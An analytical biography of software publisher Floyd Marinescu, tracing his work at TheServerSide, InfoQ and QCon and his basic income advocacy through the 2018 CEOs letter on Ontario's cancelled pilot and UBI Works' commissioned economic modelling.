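# Floyd Marinescu: from InfoQ and C4Media to UBI Works

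## Career in software publishing: TheServerSide, InfoQ and QCon

Floyd Marinescu is a Canadian software publisher who campaigns for basic income. He co-founded C4Media, which publishes the software news site InfoQ and runs the QCon conferences for programmers. In 2019 he launched UBI Works, a Canadian non-profit that makes the economic case for basic income. A basic income is a regular cash payment from the state with no work requirement, and it comes in two forms. A guaranteed basic income goes to people with low incomes and shrinks as their earnings rise. A universal basic income (UBI) goes to everyone in the same amount. Suppose the payment is $1,000 a month. If a guaranteed scheme reduces it by 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone earning $600 a month would receive $700 and someone earning $2,000 would receive nothing. Under a universal scheme, both would receive $1,000.

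### From Waterloo to TheServerSide

Marinescu entered the University of Waterloo, in Ontario, in 1997 to study computer science, attracted by its co-op programme, in which students alternate between terms of study and work. He spent a work term in Silicon Valley in his second year. According to *Unlocking human potential through a universal basic income*, the university's profile of him as a graduate, he visited a conference there during a lunch break and met the chief executive of a start-up that taught the programming language Java. He soon became the start-up's first employee, working full-time while studying for his degree, which he finished in 2002.

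The start-up, The Middleware Company, began training Java developers in 1998 and later opened a website, TheServerSide.com, to find customers for its courses, according to *The Middleware Company Launches .Net Online Community* in the trade magazine CRN. CRN dated the site to 2001, but 2000 is more likely. *Nothing But .NET at TheServerSide.net*, published by internetnews.com, gives that year, and QCon's 2009 biography, *Floyd Marinescu, Father of InfoQ*, says Marinescu managed the site from 2000 to 2005.

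TheServerSide.com began as a sideline to The Middleware Company's courses and outgrew them. By its owners' count, it had 330,000 members and 200,000 visitors a month when the company opened a sister site for .NET, Microsoft's rival to enterprise Java. Marinescu, by then general manager of communities, told internetnews.com that most independent .NET sites were "very low level", the work of people at home trading tips. His sites were for architects, who decide how large systems fit together. He later pitched InfoQ in much the same way. Most of the money came from firms selling to those readers. The company's chief operating officer told CRN that sponsorships brought in about half of its revenue, and consulting and research the rest. Microsoft paid for both while the company presented its sites as independent.

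Marinescu's first book, *EJB Design Patterns* (2002), dealt with Enterprise JavaBeans, a standard for building the server side of business software. Programmers wrote components that held the business rules, and a server product handled tasks such as security and database transactions. A correct program could easily be very slow, because every small request from one machine to another had to cross the network. The book collected design patterns for this setting, which are proven solutions to recurring problems, described so that other programmers can reuse them. One pattern puts a single component in front of many others, so that a client can request a whole job in one call. Another packs all the data that a screen needs into one object and sends it in one trip.

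*Domain-Driven Design Quickly* is a short introduction to the ideas of the software designer Eric Evans, who holds that the hard part of most business software is the business itself. He argues that programmers and business experts should agree on one vocabulary and use it in the code. If an insurer distinguishes a quote from a policy, the program should too. Where two departments mean different things by "customer", the designer keeps a separate model for each, with a boundary between them.

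Marinescu's biographies differ on this second book. The 2009 biography lists him as its author and dates it to 2005, while QCon's *Floyd Marinescu*, from 2007, lists him as managing editor of the InfoQ series it belongs to. A later QCon biography dates the book to 2006, which fits better because in May 2006 InfoQ still listed a book on domain-driven design as forthcoming.

### Leaving TheServerSide and founding InfoQ

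According to the Waterloo profile, Marinescu launched C4Media "shortly after the company sold in 2002", but other accounts place the launch several years after that. According to CRN, The Middleware Company was already a subsidiary of the software maker Veritas when the .NET site opened, and Marinescu was still running its communities. He stayed until 2005, and C4Media was a start-up in May 2006. A 2002 sale fits these accounts if it was the first of several. In *InfoQ at 10* (2016), his history of InfoQ, Marinescu writes that he "created but didn't own" TheServerSide and left it after "a series of new owners".

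Marinescu says he and a colleague, Roxanne Beverstein, left because they felt they could no longer develop the site, whereas the profile's version reads like a founder moving on after a successful sale. In the same account, he complains that technology sites under traditional media owners treated readers "more like assets to click on ads, than as people".

InfoQ went online in test form on 17 May 2006, in time for developers travelling to JavaOne, the big Java conference in San Francisco. The founders called this an "unlaunch". Tilkov (2006), one of the first editors, wrote in the blog post *InfoQ "Unlaunched"* that they "just simply had to avoid the 'beta' label", and described the site as Marinescu's initiative. InfoQ officially launched on 8 June, calling the release version 0.7 and reporting 19,249 visitors so far.

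Ten software professionals ran InfoQ. They covered Java, .NET, Ruby, agile methods (developing software in short cycles with constant feedback) and service-oriented architecture (building large systems from separate services that call one another). Each subject had editors who worked in that field. Marinescu edited the Java coverage, Obie Fernandez edited Ruby, and Stefan Tilkov and Miko Matsumura shared service-oriented architecture.

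InfoQ's test-launch notice described C4Media's founders, without naming them, as the creators of TheServerSide, "seasoned industry executives, and committers of key open source projects" (programmers with the right to change a project's code). The creators of TheServerSide were Marinescu and Beverstein, but the executives are harder to identify. Alexandru Popescu was one of the committers. InfoQ (2008) introduced him as its chief architect and co-founder, and he had also co-founded TestNG, a tool for testing Java programs.

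Tim Bray, one of the designers of the XML data format, gave an early outside opinion of the site in a 2006 blog post titled *InfoQ*. He described it as "somewhat along the same lines as TheServerSide" but with a wider range. He supported anyone trying new models now that traditional technology journalism had collapsed. He was less keen on InfoQ's interview with him, which was so long that his attention wandered after about ten minutes.

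Within a year, InfoQ launched QCon with JAOO, a Danish software conference that had run for ten years and drew more than 1,000 people annually. The first edition took place in London from 12 to 16 March 2007, with two days of tutorials and three of talks in 12 parallel tracks, according to JAOO's announcement. Speakers included Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer. A San Francisco edition followed that November, which InfoQ recounted in *Key Takeaway Points and Lessons Learned from QCon San Francisco 2007*. Marinescu credits Trifork, the Danish company behind JAOO, with letting InfoQ start a conference far sooner than it could have alone.

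### How C4Media works

C4Media is short for Community4Media. Working engineers supply the knowledge, other engineers come to read or hear it, and companies pay to reach that audience. InfoQ's editors choose the news and summarise it themselves. At its launch, InfoQ emphasised that it had "an editorial team – as opposed to a computer" and did not use non-technical journalists.

Most of InfoQ's writers have other jobs. In 2016 Marinescu counted more than 200 developers who wrote or translated for the site part time, across all its languages, "as a way for them to learn, give back, and network". He called them the site's "secret sauce". He did not say in that account whether, or how much, they were paid.

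InfoQ chooses its subjects according to a theory about how technologies spread. A few innovators try a new tool first, then early adopters, and only later the cautious majority. InfoQ tries to catch an idea in the first two stages and have someone who has used it write about it for senior engineers, before most of them need to decide whether to adopt it. InfoQ described this as its founding "editorial bet" in *The Technology Adoption Curve, Twenty Years On* (2026), and listed the same elements, including peer review of the articles, in an anniversary notice (InfoQ, 2026). However, when InfoQ (2016) listed its most popular pieces from ten years, the top one was "A Brief Introduction to REST", a primer on a style of web programming that was by then well established.

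C4Media's income comes from sponsors and conference tickets. InfoQ opened with five technology companies as founding sponsors: Compuware, IBM, Terracotta, Symantec and Cassatt. It also carries sponsored content beside its own. Early buyers of tickets for the first QCon London could save £230, according to InfoQ. Marinescu wrote in 2016 that the company "became a sustainable business fairly quickly", without giving revenue or profit. He objected to sites that treat readers as ad-clickers, but he evidently accepted sponsors. C4Media depends on them much as The Middleware Company did, though it also runs conferences and has one of its founders in charge.

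Marinescu planned versions in other languages from the start, because he thought programmers in countries such as China, Japan and Brazil were hearing about new techniques late. By 2016 the English InfoQ and its conferences had more than 33 full-time staff, the Brazilian operation had 10 and the Chinese one had more than 40. A partner ran the French site with about 20 developers as editors. QCon took place in eight cities in five countries.

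### Managing a company without an office

C4Media has no central workplace, and its employees work from home. In 2013, long before remote work became common, Marinescu gave a talk at QCon San Francisco called "Culture and Happiness in Virtual Teams". He had been running the company this way for seven years. The talk's abstract, in QCon's *Floyd Marinescu*, starts from Dan Pink's book *Drive*, which traces motivation to a purpose beyond pay, control over one's own work, and the chance to get better at it. Marinescu argued that remote teams need these more than other teams do.

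He then linked the theory to management practices. He said leaders should act as coaches rather than managers, and a new employee should take responsibility for a whole process and its results rather than receive tasks one at a time, as under a conventional manager. The company held regular meetings to keep people aligned, set objectives each quarter, and shared its performance figures openly so that people who never met could see how the work was going and have grounds to trust one another. Its tools were ordinary for the time: Skype, email, the office message board Yammer, and kanban boards, on which each task is a card that moves from column to column until it is done. *Culture and Happiness in Virtual Teams*, the recording of the talk, also links the practices to a sense of progress.

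He returned to the subject in a May 2014 InfoQ interview, *Floyd Marinescu on Leading Distributed Teams*. According to InfoQ, the company then had 35 full-time staff and 150 part-time contributors around the world. Two years later, he called remote work "the work life of the future".

It is harder to judge whether the methods made people stay. Marinescu claims a high retention rate and the Waterloo profile reports little turnover, but neither gives a figure. The most specific testimony is from Charles Humble, then InfoQ's head of editorial. In a talk abstract in QCon's *Distributed Teams*, Humble wrote that C4Media was his second all-remote employer and the first where the arrangement worked as well as sharing an office would. Humble was speaking at his employer's conference, but the comparison with an earlier job gives his account some weight.

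### Growth, and the decision not to sell

Every readership figure for InfoQ comes from the company or from a biography of its chief executive. InfoQ (2007) reported 90,000 visitors for January of that year, and QCon's speaker pages give later counts. Two higher figures have no firm date. One is in InfoQ's *Floyd Marinescu* (2006), a profile page whose text was clearly written after 2006. The other is in Common Wealth Canada's *Floyd Marinescu*, on the site of a policy project Marinescu founded.

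| Date | Visitors to InfoQ | QCon attendance per year | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | 90,000 a month | – | InfoQ |
| 2009 | 370,000 a month | – | QCon |
| 2012 | 600,000 a month | – | QCon |
| 2013 | 800,000 a month | 6,000 | QCon |
| 2016 | – | over 7,000 | Marinescu |
| Undated | 1.5 million a month | over 7,000 | InfoQ |
| Undated | 1.2 million "online" | 8,000 | Common Wealth Canada |

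The upward trend to 2013 is believable, but the exact values deserve some caution. The 2009 and 2012 biographies are nearly identical except for the visitor count, and both rank InfoQ as the 650th most influential site on the internet, which suggests that nobody rechecked the rest. The last two rows may reflect a decline or a different way of counting. Full-time staff grew far less than readership. C4Media had 30 full-time staff in 2013, and the Waterloo profile, written after 2022, mentions just over 40, in 12 countries.

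Marinescu told the University of Waterloo that he started C4Media with "a Silicon Valley mindset", planning to build a company, make a lot of money and "flip it". He changed his mind because he thought the service was useful and enjoyed building the company's culture, and he describes having to "deprogram" himself from the romance of the serial entrepreneur. He was recalling this years later, but his account is consistent with what he wrote in 2016, when he hoped that InfoQ would last another 100 years, "like the New York Times". His years at TheServerSide under successive owners may also have influenced him, though he does not make that connection himself.

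Keeping the company gave Marinescu an income and, as it became established, time. He has used some of C4Media's profits to fund work for social change, though the profile does not give the amounts, and has spent more and more of his time on basic income.

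## The turn to basic income and the 2018 letter from business leaders

Marinescu traces his interest in basic income to his childhood in a working-class family that was short of money. "Money was a source of a lot of conflict in my house," he told the University of Waterloo, and he believed that financial security would have made his family's life much better. He was also a *Star Trek* fan and wondered how the real world could become a society without poverty, like the one in the show. Basic income seemed to him to be much of the solution, and he recalled being amazed that "a market system without poverty" was possible.

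Marinescu came to basic income as someone who wanted to keep markets. In an August 2018 podcast that VICE later quoted, he called it "a conservative idea". He also argues that security makes people inventive, and gives Newton and Botticelli as examples of innovators who had the means to experiment. Two examples are weak evidence for a general claim, but they help explain why he talks about basic income as a way to release people's potential as well as a remedy for poverty.

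By autumn 2018 Marinescu was on the board of the Basic Income Canada Network, which campaigns for a national basic income. Paul Vallée, chief executive of the Ottawa IT company Pythian, was also on the board, according to IT World Canada's *Ontario tech CEOs ask Doug Ford to reinstate basic income pilot*. Together they defended an Ontario basic income trial that the province had already decided to end.

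### The Ontario pilot

Ontario's Liberal government had asked Hugh Segal, a former Conservative senator, how to test a basic income. In *Finding a Better Way*, Segal (2016) recommended raising poor people's incomes to 75 per cent of the Low Income Measure, a poverty line equal to half the median household income, adjusted for household size. The payment would replace the province's disability benefit and its ordinary welfare programme, Ontario Works, along with much of the monitoring they involved. Segal advised against testing a payment to all adults, so the pilot tested a guaranteed basic income rather than a UBI.

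Premier Kathleen Wynne announced the pilot in April 2017. Under the Ontario government's rules, a single person could receive up to $16,989 a year and a couple up to $24,027, less half of any earned income, for up to three years. People with disabilities could receive another $500 a month. Participants were aged 18 to 64, with incomes under $34,000 if single or $48,000 as a couple.

A single person earning $10,000 lost $5,000 of the payment and received $11,989, for a total income of $21,989. The payment reached zero at earnings of $33,978, which explains the $34,000 limit. If $16,989 was 75 per cent of the Low Income Measure, the full measure was about $22,650. Before other tax credits and benefits, the person earning $10,000 was still slightly below that level, and someone with no earnings was 25 per cent below.

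The province enrolled about 4,000 people in and around Hamilton, Brantford and Thunder Bay, and in the town of Lindsay. Another 2,000 or more joined a comparison group, whose members answered surveys but received no basic income. Outside researchers could compare the two groups to estimate how the payments affected health, housing, education and work. Lindsay had no comparison group because the researchers wanted to study effects on the whole community there, such as changes in hospital use.

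Segal had wanted to test several payment levels and several rates for reducing payments as earnings rose, to find the mix that cut poverty most without discouraging work. The province's published rules had only one formula, so even a completed pilot could not have shown whether taking back 30 cents of each dollar earned would work better than taking back 50.

### The cancellation

Enrolment in the pilot finished in April 2018. Doug Ford's Progressive Conservatives, who had promised to keep the pilot, won the provincial election in June. The Associated Press (2018) reported that the social services minister, Lisa MacLeod, announced on 31 July that the government was scrapping it.

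MacLeod gave several reasons over the following days and weeks. HuffPost Canada, which put the programme's budget at $150 million over three years, reported that she called it "broken" and "certainly not going to be sustainable". In Lethbridge News Now's *Ontario government defends move to axe basic income pilot project* (2018), she described it as a disincentive and said ministry staff had told the government that it did not help people become "independent contributors to the economy". She told the legislature that the Liberals had struggled to sign people up and that the project had since lost over 25 per cent of its participants, according to CHAT News Today's *Ontario’s basic income pilot project ‘failing,’ says Tory government*. She also objected that a project for fewer than 4,000 people offered nothing to the nearly two million Ontarians in poverty.

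That last objection misses the purpose of an experiment, which is to learn from a few people before paying many. The figure for lost participants, if correct, was a more serious problem, because people who leave a trial may differ from those who stay, which can distort the comparison. MacLeod had no results on work to cite. According to the National Observer, nobody had measured the pilot's success since the baseline survey.

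Cost was the better argument, though it applied more to a permanent programme than to the trial. The trial's budget came to $12,500 a year per participant. At that rate, a scheme for a million adults would cost $12.5 billion a year before any savings on existing welfare. In OBJ's *Pythian CEO Paul Vallée pushing Ontario government to restore basic income pilot*, Vallée answered that the province had set up the experiment to find out the true cost. He said poverty already costs the public money through health care, services and lost taxes, so the question was how much more a basic income would cost, if anything. Segal had cited an estimate that poverty cost Ontario between $32.2 billion and $38.3 billion in 2008, but much of that was lost economic output, and no one knew how much of it a basic income would recover.

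### The argument of the open letter

Marinescu and Vallée circulated their letter among executives for weeks. They released it on 18 October at Queen's Park, the seat of Ontario's legislature, under the name CEOs for Basic Income. Mike Schreiner, leader of the Ontario Green Party, presented the group, according to BIEN, an international basic income network. The letter asked Ford and MacLeod to let the pilot run.

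The authors began with the labour market. They named four trends, which insauga's *These Business Owners Want Doug Ford to Keep the Basic Income Pilot* (2018) listed:

- Software and artificial intelligence were displacing workers.
- Globalisation had moved beyond factories to entry-level and mid-level office work.
- Employers were turning to part-time, contract and gig work.
- Companies such as Amazon were taking a growing share of their markets.

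Vallée had seen the first trend as a supplier, since Pythian helps other businesses automate. He told IT World Canada that programmers hate repetitive work and had automated it without realising that businesses would use the results to "erode our social ladder".

The business leaders based their case on the damage they saw in the kind of jobs people already had, rather than on a forecast of mass unemployment. They pointed out that unemployment in Canada was at its lowest since 1976. But the share of Ontarians in low-income jobs, they wrote, had nearly doubled since 2001, to 30 per cent, and the share of Canadians in minimum-wage jobs had risen fivefold since 1997.

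The two comparisons use different starting years, different populations and different definitions of a bad job, and IT World Canada printed them without a source. The 30 per cent figure depends on the threshold for "low-income", which the quoted passage doesn't give. When a government raises the minimum wage, more workers end up earning it, even though their pay has gone up. Segal listed increases in the minimum wage among Ontario's recent measures against poverty. He also reported that 15.9 per cent of Ontarians aged 18 to 64 were poor in 2014, a share that had stayed fairly constant in recent years. Low-paid jobs could still have multiplied without raising that share, because a badly paid worker may live with someone who earns more. But the near-doubling is unsupported and a poor guide to how many people were in poverty.

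The link to automation is also hard to establish from Marinescu's examples. In one, a New York hotel manager told him that automation had cut the staff from 2,500 in the 1980s to 1,500, a story Benns retells in *Basic income still alive as a policy option*. This is evidence of fewer jobs at one hotel, but it does not show what happened to the wages of those who stayed or what jobs those who left took next.

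The second step of the argument was that the money would go straight back to local businesses. "Those who have the least, spend the most by share of income," the letter said, as quoted in CHCH's *CEOs urge Ford government to reinstate basic income*. The business leaders called their support "enlightened self-interest". Poor households do tend to spend more of any extra dollar than rich ones, but taxes to fund the payments would reduce what other people spend. The gain to business is the difference, which the letter did not estimate. The group's press release, CNW's *Canadian CEOs Bring Case for Basic Income to Queen's Park* (2018), nevertheless promised "the greatest economic stimulus in Ontario's history".

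The release also promised that a universal basic income would eliminate poverty, although the pilot it defended was neither universal nor generous enough to lift a person without other income to the Low Income Measure. The letter was more careful, expressing "no partiality" to the Liberals' scheme and describing it as good enough to test the main ideas.

### Would people stop working?

The third step was the request for data, which was also a reply to MacLeod. If a basic income discouraged work, the letter argued, the government should want the trial to finish so that it could prove its case, and if it encouraged work, every party could build on the idea. Vallée told OBJ it was "just disingenuous" to cancel an experiment that would measure the effect and then give that effect as the reason for cancelling.

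This is a good argument against the stated reason for cancelling, but it would not have persuaded a minister who thought the programme unaffordable regardless of its effect on work. The trial could compare the working hours of people with and without payments. With about 4,000 recipients in a few places, however, it could not show how a province-wide scheme, and the taxes to fund it, would affect the economy.

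Vallée also told OBJ that he had seen no evidence that a guaranteed income discourages people from looking for work. But Mincome, a Manitoba trial that ran from 1974 to 1978, and the other income experiments of that decade found a small work disincentive over three years, according to a critique of the Ontario pilot in The Conversation. This finding contradicts Vallée's statement, but such a small effect gives little support to MacLeod's picture of a programme that kept people from getting "back on track".

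IT World Canada asked whether the firms would pay for the trial themselves. Vallée said this was unrealistic. He estimated the cost at about $50 million a year, which matches the government's budget. He said the signatories were "ready to do our fair share" but that paying for the whole trial would mean sacrificing their profitability. The sum was a little over 3 per cent of the $1.5 billion in annual revenue that the site reported for them. That would be a large share of most companies' profits, so his answer was reasonable. It also meant that the executives were asking taxpayers to pay for a policy that the executives expected to benefit their businesses.

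### Critics on the left

Marinescu told the *Toronto Star* that he hoped Progressive Conservatives would see basic income as "a conservative-leaning approach". VICE agreed with that description but saw it as a flaw in the pilot, arguing that the trial preserved the existing order when it could have prepared Ontario for an economy with less work. The payment was below a living wage, and recipients had to leave other social assistance to get it. People who had been on disability support kept their drug and dental benefits but lost help with the cost of medical devices.

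VICE also saw a resemblance to American conservatives who favour a basic income as a way to abolish food stamps and housing assistance. The letter's promise to "replace inefficient welfare programs" gave some grounds for this worry, but Segal had specifically advised against testing a single cheque in place of all social supports.

Even so, VICE wanted the pilot back, calling the cancellation cruel to people who had trusted the government enough to enrol. It contrasted payments of up to $1,400 a month with the $343 a month that it said Ontario Works paid. The real gap was probably smaller, though still large for someone with nothing else to live on. By Segal's figures, a single person on Ontario Works received roughly 45 per cent of the Low Income Measure, or about $790 a month, against $1,320 under his proposal.

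### Who signed, and how many

Reports differ on how many business leaders signed the letter. Signatures kept arriving after the launch, and UBI Works (2019), the non-profit that grew out of the letter, gave a higher count the following summer.

| Date | Signatories | Combined annual revenue | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2018 | over 100 | $1.4 billion | CNW |
| October 2018 | at least 112 | $1.5 billion | IT World Canada |
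| 23 October 2018 | – | over $2.1 billion | insauga |
| 29 August 2019 | over 120 | – | UBI Works |
| Undated, after the cancellation | about 130 | – | Benns |
| After 2022 | over 170 | $1.5 billion | University of Waterloo |

The head counts are consistent with a single growing list, but the revenue figures are not. A large company could have joined in the days after the launch and raised the total to $2.1 billion, but the total should not then have fallen to $1.5 billion as the list grew. The university may have repeated an early figure, or insauga's figure may be wrong. None of these sources explains how the group calculated the total.

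The best-known signatory was Michael Tamblyn, chief executive of the e-reader company Kobo. Most ran small or mid-sized firms. According to the university, the 170 or so signatories employed more than 5,300 people, an average of about 31 each. Only a third ran technology companies, according to insauga, so the letter had support beyond its authors' own industry.

Marinescu told HuffPost Canada that business people who understood the issues were "almost overwhelmingly in favour" of basic income. The letter cannot establish that, because its signatories were volunteers, and the historical record suggests otherwise. *If the Work Requirement is Strong*, a study of how business groups in Canada and the United States responded to earlier proposals, found that their apparent disagreements hid a shared opposition to universal and unconditional schemes. The letter did show that some employers disagreed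 with that position, which was useful to a campaign that wanted conservatives to listen.

### The end of the payments

The government did not reverse its decision. A ministry spokesperson told IT World Canada that the ministry's focus was now "a smooth transition" for participants, and that a 100-day review of social assistance would produce a plan in November. Vallée had not expected a reversal, and told OBJ that he hoped to hold the government to account and to have an effect over the longer term.

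Payments ended in March 2019, about two years after Wynne announced the pilot. Recipients then sued the province. A judge dismissed their class action in 2020, but the Court of Appeal revived part of it, including a claim for breach of contract, according to Law360 Canada's *Ontario Court of Appeal gives new life to class action*. The case now covers everyone enrolled in the payment group, according to the certification notice in Cavalluzzo's *Basic Income Class Action* (2026).

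## UBI Works: research, campaigns and political results

Marinescu launched UBI Works on 29 August 2019, five months after payments in the Ontario pilot ended. In the launch announcement, he called basic income "an urgent economic need" because the trends named in the 2018 letter were reducing most people's share of national income. UBI Works planned to sponsor research, turn it into arguments for the public and eventually propose a national scheme. Marinescu wanted to give the economic benefits as much weight as the familiar argument about poverty.

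Marinescu has led UBI Works from the start, and HuffPost Canada described him in 2020 as its executive director. According to *UBI Works* (2026), a wiki entry written by a language model, the organisation's website lists a team of four: Marinescu (founder), Ben Earle (general manager), Liam Wilkinson (public relations) and Ken Yang (media and content).

It is less clear who funds UBI Works. The C4Media profits that Marinescu puts into social change may be one source, but the University of Waterloo does not say whether any go to UBI Works.

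### The Canada Child Benefit study

UBI Works began by commissioning a study of the economic effects of an existing program, the Canada Child Benefit, a tax-free payment to families with children under 18 that shrinks as their income rises. The Canadian Centre for Economic Analysis (CANCEA) carried out the study and summarised the results in a later report, *Potential Economic Impacts and Reach of Basic Income Programs in Canada* (2020). In 2017–18 the government paid $24 billion to 3.7 million families. CANCEA estimated that these payments helped lift 277,000 families out of poverty, contributed about $50 billion to GDP and brought in $15 billion of government revenue.

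That is about two dollars of economic activity for each dollar paid, but it doesn't mean the benefit made the economy $50 billion larger. Without it, the government could have taxed less or spent the money on something else, which would also have produced activity. When CANCEA later modelled a basic income and charged households for it, the extra GDP in the fifth year was about a third of the money paid out.

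BIEN noted that the benefit might not count as a basic income because it depends on income, and a reader objected that this was opinion presented as news. The benefit works like a guaranteed basic income, but only for parents, and it averages about $6,500 a year per family. It provides little evidence of what childless adults would do with a payment large enough to live on.

### Recovery UBI

In August 2020 UBI Works published Recovery UBI, its plan for a national basic income after the pandemic. At the time, the federal government was paying $2,000 every four weeks through the Canada Emergency Response Benefit to people who had lost work because of COVID-19.

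The plan combined the two forms of basic income. Every adult would receive $500 a month, whatever they earned. For people with no other income, a guaranteed basic income would raise the total to $2,000 a month for a single person and $3,000 for a couple. The government would reduce this second part by 50 cents for each dollar earned and by a dollar for each dollar of most other government benefits. A single person earning $18,000 a year would receive $15,000, of which $6,000 was the universal payment. A couple earning $85,000 would receive only their two universal payments, worth $12,000, before any new taxes.

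The Tamarack Institute, a Canadian charity that works on poverty, reported a projected cost of $199 billion for the plan, roughly what the government expected to spend on COVID-19 that year. The comparison is a weak test of affordability because a basic income would continue after emergency spending ended. The institute also said that Canada could fund the plan without raising personal income taxes, eliminating social services or adding to the national debt.

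That left other taxes. Humber's *Jetburst UBI*, a student poster that cites UBI Works' page of funding options, lists taxes on land and natural resources, corporations, financial transactions and very large fortunes, along with an end to tax shelters. It also includes $99 billion in cuts to government programmes. If UBI Works had the same cuts in mind, they would be hard to reconcile with its promise to protect social services.

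### The modelling behind the $80 billion claim

According to the wiki entry *UBI Works*, the organisation says a national guaranteed income could add $80 billion a year to the economy and create 600,000 jobs. The figures come from modelling that UBI Works commissioned and CANCEA published in December 2020. CANCEA says it alone decided the method and contents.

CANCEA used a computer model that simulated more than 38 million people, as well as businesses and governments. It added the payments, took the money to fund them from households, businesses or lenders, and compared the result with a forecast without a basic income. It tested two schemes. One was a more generous version of the Ontario pilot, which guaranteed a single person $24,000 a year and cost $122 billion in the first year. The other was Recovery UBI, which CANCEA estimated would cost $235 billion, $36 billion more than the figure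 in the plan.

For Recovery UBI, the results depend heavily on who pays:

| Who pays | Extra GDP, year 5 | Extra jobs, year 5 | Extra GDP, year 25 | Extra jobs, year 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households | $46 billion | 346,000 | $134 billion | 916,000 |
| Households 90%, businesses 10% | $35 billion | 279,000 | $0 | 106,000 |
| Half borrowed at first, households the rest | $79 billion | 593,000 | $86 billion | 627,000 |
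| Half borrowed at first, then households 90% and businesses 10% of the rest | $74 billion | 554,000 | −$28 billion | −69,000 |

The $80 billion and 600,000 jobs match the year-five results for the scheme in which the government at first borrows half the cost and households pay the rest. Borrowing falls to zero over ten years, but by year eight it has added debt equal to 23 per cent of GDP. UBI Works had said that Recovery UBI need not add to the debt. Without borrowing, the year-five gain is only slightly more than half as large.

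As in the 2018 letter, the growth comes from moving money to people who spend more of it. CANCEA assumed that households would pay in proportion to their income above the poverty line, so the richest would pay the most. Borrowing adds to spending at first because taxpayers supply only half the money, but the interest later strains the government's finances. Taxing businesses leaves them less to invest. CANCEA's president, Paul Smetanin, told the *Toronto Star* that "the economic impacts start to deteriorate quite quickly" (Kennedy, 2020, *Basic income hailed as key in kickstarting the economy*).

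CANCEA also assumed that businesses would meet 95 per cent of the new demand by selling more and only 5 per cent by raising prices, and that interest rates would stay the same. It based the first assumption on Bank of Canada research. But the largest job gains it projected are close to the number of people unemployed in Canada in 2019. With so few people left to hire, employers would probably have to raise wages faster, and the central bank might well raise interest rates.

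CANCEA also concluded from earlier experiments that a basic income has no meaningful effect on paid work. Many economists disagree. In comments quoted by HuffPost Canada, Carl Gomez of the property-data firm CoStar Group argued that the payments would discourage work and that the taxes to fund them would discourage better-paid work. Marinescu answered that people who stop working mostly do so to look after children or study. The experiments he relied on give some support for that but, like the Ontario pilot, could not test the effect of the taxes.

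### Does the growth exceed the cost?

The University of Waterloo says the modelling shows that a basic income would "grow the economy by more than it costs". In CANCEA's results, this is true only of the smaller scheme, and only if businesses pay none of the cost. Even then, the extra GDP each year does not match that year's cost until year 18, or year 20 if the government borrows half at first. Under Recovery UBI, the extra GDP reaches 85 per cent of the cost after 25 years.

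The figures also imply that the payments lose value over time. If the $134 billion that Recovery UBI adds in year 25 is 85 per cent of its cost, the cost that year is about $158 billion in constant dollars. That is a third less than in the first year, although the population has grown. The most likely explanation is that CANCEA did not raise the payments with inflation. After 25 years of 2 per cent inflation, $24,000 would buy what about $15,000 bought at the start. If the payments kept up with prices, even the smaller scheme might not reach the break-even point within 25 years.

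The government would collect only part of the extra GDP as tax. In year five, Recovery UBI would bring in at most $23 billion in new tax revenue, about a tenth of its cost that year. HuffPost Canada made the offset look much larger by comparing five years of new revenue, $109 billion, with one year's cost.

In the published highlights, *Potential Economic Impacts and Reach of Basic Income Programs in Canada* (2020), UBI Works and CANCEA promised a "self-sustaining investment" with "a minimal tax increase". CANCEA had looked for a version in which new tax revenue would repay the borrowed money, with interest, within 25 years. For Recovery UBI, the government would borrow 48 per cent of the cost at first, and households would pay the rest, about $122 billion in the first year. Many households would get back more than they paid, but this is not a minimal tax increase in the usual sense.

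Most of the cost of a basic income is money that moves from some Canadians to others, so it does not have to pay for itself to be worth having. CANCEA wrote that it did not intend to "make the case for basic income on macroeconomic grounds", but UBI Works used its report to make that case.

### The Saskatchewan study

A second line of research looked at how much a basic income would save by reducing the harm poverty does. For *Basic Income* (2023), which UBI Works funded, Findlay, Kalagnanam and colleagues at the University of Saskatchewan interviewed 35 people, including health economists, criminologists, farmers' representatives and staff of food banks and shelters. They then put a money value on the expected improvements, allowing for what would have happened anyway and for other causes.

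They estimated the benefits at $26.6 billion and the net cost at $25.1 billion, a return of $1.06 for each dollar. The researchers call this extremely conservative because they could not put a dollar value on benefits such as dignity and peace of mind. But the margin is thin, and it depends on a cost estimate adapted from work for the Basic Income Canada Network, where Marinescu was a board member in 2018. UBI Works later gave a net cost of $36 billion for a guaranteed basic income. The two schemes differ, but at that cost the same benefits would return 74 cents on the dollar.

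### British Columbia's expert panel

In January 2021, a month after the CANCEA report, a panel appointed by British Columbia's government rejected basic income as the main part of the province's income support. David Green, an economist at the University of British Columbia, chaired the panel, and the other members were Jonathan Rhys Kesselman and Lindsay Tedds. They drew on more than 40 commissioned studies and ran 1,640 simulations of different schemes.

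Cost was one reason. The panel estimated that a UBI guaranteeing a single person $20,000 a year would cost $51 billion and roughly double the province's spending, while income-tested support could reduce poverty as much for far less. Similarly, in CANCEA's model, Recovery UBI costs $113 billion a year more than the smaller scheme but lifts only about 6,100 more families out of poverty. The case for paying everyone therefore has to rest on economic growth or on a belief that everyone is owed a share.

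The panel also accounted for the effects of the taxes. Higher income taxes would reduce the reward for work for everyone who paid them, and some people would find ways to avoid them. CANCEA did not specify which taxes would raise the money. The federal government could draw on a larger tax base than British Columbia's, but it would also have more people to pay.

Marinescu and the panel disagreed more fundamentally about what poor people need. Marinescu sees cash as security that lets people choose their own path. The panel thought real autonomy also required health care, education and housing, and that people's needs were too varied to meet "simply with a cheque from the government". It made 65 recommendations, including targeted help for young people leaving care and women fleeing violence. It also advised against a pilot, which the 2018 letter had requested, because a temporary trial cannot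 show long-term effects or test the taxes.

Hugh Segal, who had designed the Ontario pilot, replied that the recommendations would not reduce poverty. Evelyn Forget, an economist who has studied Manitoba's 1970s trial, agreed with the changes but thought they did not go far enough.

### The Parliamentary Budget Officer's costing

*A Distributional Analysis of a National Guaranteed Basic Income* (2025), by the Parliamentary Budget Officer, who provides Parliament with independent financial analysis, is the latest official estimate of a national scheme. It uses the Ontario pilot's formula for the whole country. In 2025 a single person with no other income would receive $21,903 a year and a couple $30,975.

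The cost depends on how the scheme defines a family. If adults who live with their parents count as separate families, the scheme costs $107 billion in 2025, not counting any effect on how much people work. If the government counts the income of all relatives in the home, it costs $53 billion. Under the first definition, a 22-year-old with no income could receive the full amount while living with wealthy parents.

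| | Adult relatives counted separately | All relatives at home counted together |
|---|---|---|
| Gross cost in 2025 | $107 billion | $53 billion |
| Fall in the official poverty rate | 34% | 40% |
| Change in hours worked | −1.4% | −1.1% |
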